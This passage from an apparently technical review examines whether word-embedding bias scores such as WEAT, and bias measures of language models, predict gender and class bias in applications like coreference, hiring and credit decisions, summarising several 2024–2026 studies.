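Their WEAT tests also measured different stereotypes from those tested in the programs. A test about mathematics and the arts may be a poor guide to whether a program links *doctor* with *he*. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) therefore took WEAT's words from the application's own test. For coreference, these were the stereotyped occupations in WinoBias and the pronouns *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*. Katô and Miyao made 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias, using the same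 two techniques as the earlier study.

| Application | Correlation with matched words | Correlation with standard WEAT words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, by gender of target | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

WEAT seemed to predict coreference bias very well or not at all, depending on the test words. But Katô and Miyao also changed the words they used to alter the vectors. In the matched tests, they moved the WinoBias occupations directly, which made both scores more likely to change together. Matching didn't help much with hate speech. They suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a message hateful, whereas a WinoBias question depends directly on how a program links an occupation with a pronoun.

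A bias score of zero doesn't mean that an application is unbiased, even if the score correlates well with the application's bias. Vectors with a matched WEAT score of zero still gave a coreference gap of about 10 points. The problem is worse for hard debiasing, where a matched test that used only *he* and *she* would give zero for every neutralized occupation, even though Zhao and colleagues still measured a gap of 15.7 points. Using the application's words in a bias test makes the score more relevant, but the score is uninformative if the debiasing method used the same words.

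### Newer language models

Recent studies of language models also disagree about the link, though most measure bias in a model's answers instead of its vectors. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues for a link and attributes some of the earlier negative results to mismatched measures. When it used the same measures for the model and the task, it found that a model's bias can carry over into prompted tasks.

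In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reducing bias rather than only measuring correlations. They retrained three models on questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training objective penalised the squared difference between the two answers' probabilities, as well as changes in the model's behaviour on neutral prompts. The models then made or supported predictions about credit, employment and income. Fairness improved in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy.

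This is good evidence that reducing a model's bias can help an application, but it isn't evidence for projection, because the method changes the whole model and never computes a gender direction. The training questions, like the predictions, were about money and work, so the result agrees with Katô and Miyao's finding that the two should concern the same stereotype.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found no such link for social class. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, estimated how likely people with various Chilean surnames were to have attended a prestigious university or school. They also scored applicants who differed only in surname. Gemini's estimates were 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but it scored the applicants almost identically.

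Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Each profile also contained four kinds of relevant evidence, which may have left the surname with little influence on the decisions. There is stronger evidence that five models made practically equal decisions, even though most of those five had strong associations.

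Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed an "expertise" direction inside a model from handwritten sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their beginner counterparts. Users' stated gender affected their position along this direction but hardly changed the reading level of the answers. The paper is inconsistent about how firm the gender effect is, since one caption reports no significant differences by gender or race. Pushing Gemma-2-2B along the direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%. This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that the smaller differences between women and men do.

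An application's results also depend on how it reads a model's output. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six models built to choose between fixed options. Asked who wrote a child's phrase that gave no clue to gender, one model gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy", but chose "girl" in 89% of the answers that named one of the two. A small, consistent preference can thus become a large one when a program uses only the top answer, but it can also have little effect. In yes-or-no decisions about people, five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men, but swapping the gender changed only 1–3.5% of the six models' top answers.

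*Bias in Language Models* (2024) therefore recommends replacing artificial "trick tests" with tests based on realistic uses. Its evidence covers seven models and three tasks. Some recruitment research already takes this approach. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) uses biographies to audit embedding models because biographies resemble résumés. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) also uses biographies, and found that deleting gendered words left implicit clues to gender in all nine embedding models it tested.

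WEAT is also still in use. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 for job postings in two embedding models, in line with the bias it observed in chat models. But the embedding models and chat models were different models, so the agreement can't show that a model's WEAT score predicts its own behaviour.

### Which choices have changed an application

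Only the exempt list has been tested directly. Using it widened the biography gap to 11.9 points, from 6.9 with no words exempted. This test compared one list with no list, so it doesn't show how much a better list would help. The court-decision experiment can't show this either.

Dev and Phillips removed gender directions computed from different lists of seed pairs, as did Karve and colleagues, but both groups tested only the vectors. The biography and coreference experiments each used one set of pairs, and the hiring experiments with language models didn't compare lists either. Karve and colleagues' WEAT scores were nearly constant across lists, but this is only weak evidence that the choice matters little to an application, because WEAT is a poor guide to how debiasing affects applications.

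Zhao and colleagues warned that mistakes by the classifier that chooses exempt words would affect the program that uses the vectors, but they didn't test this. Tests that compare ways of choosing exempt words use analogies and SemBias, so they don't measure that effect. RAN-Debias had a much smaller coreference gap, but in a version that also moved neighbouring words apart, so the choice of words may not explain the result. In biographies, a better classifier would probably change the gap by much less than 5 points. Most of the gender signal there comes from words such as *she* and *his*, which any sensible list exempts, and the classifier sorts rarer words.
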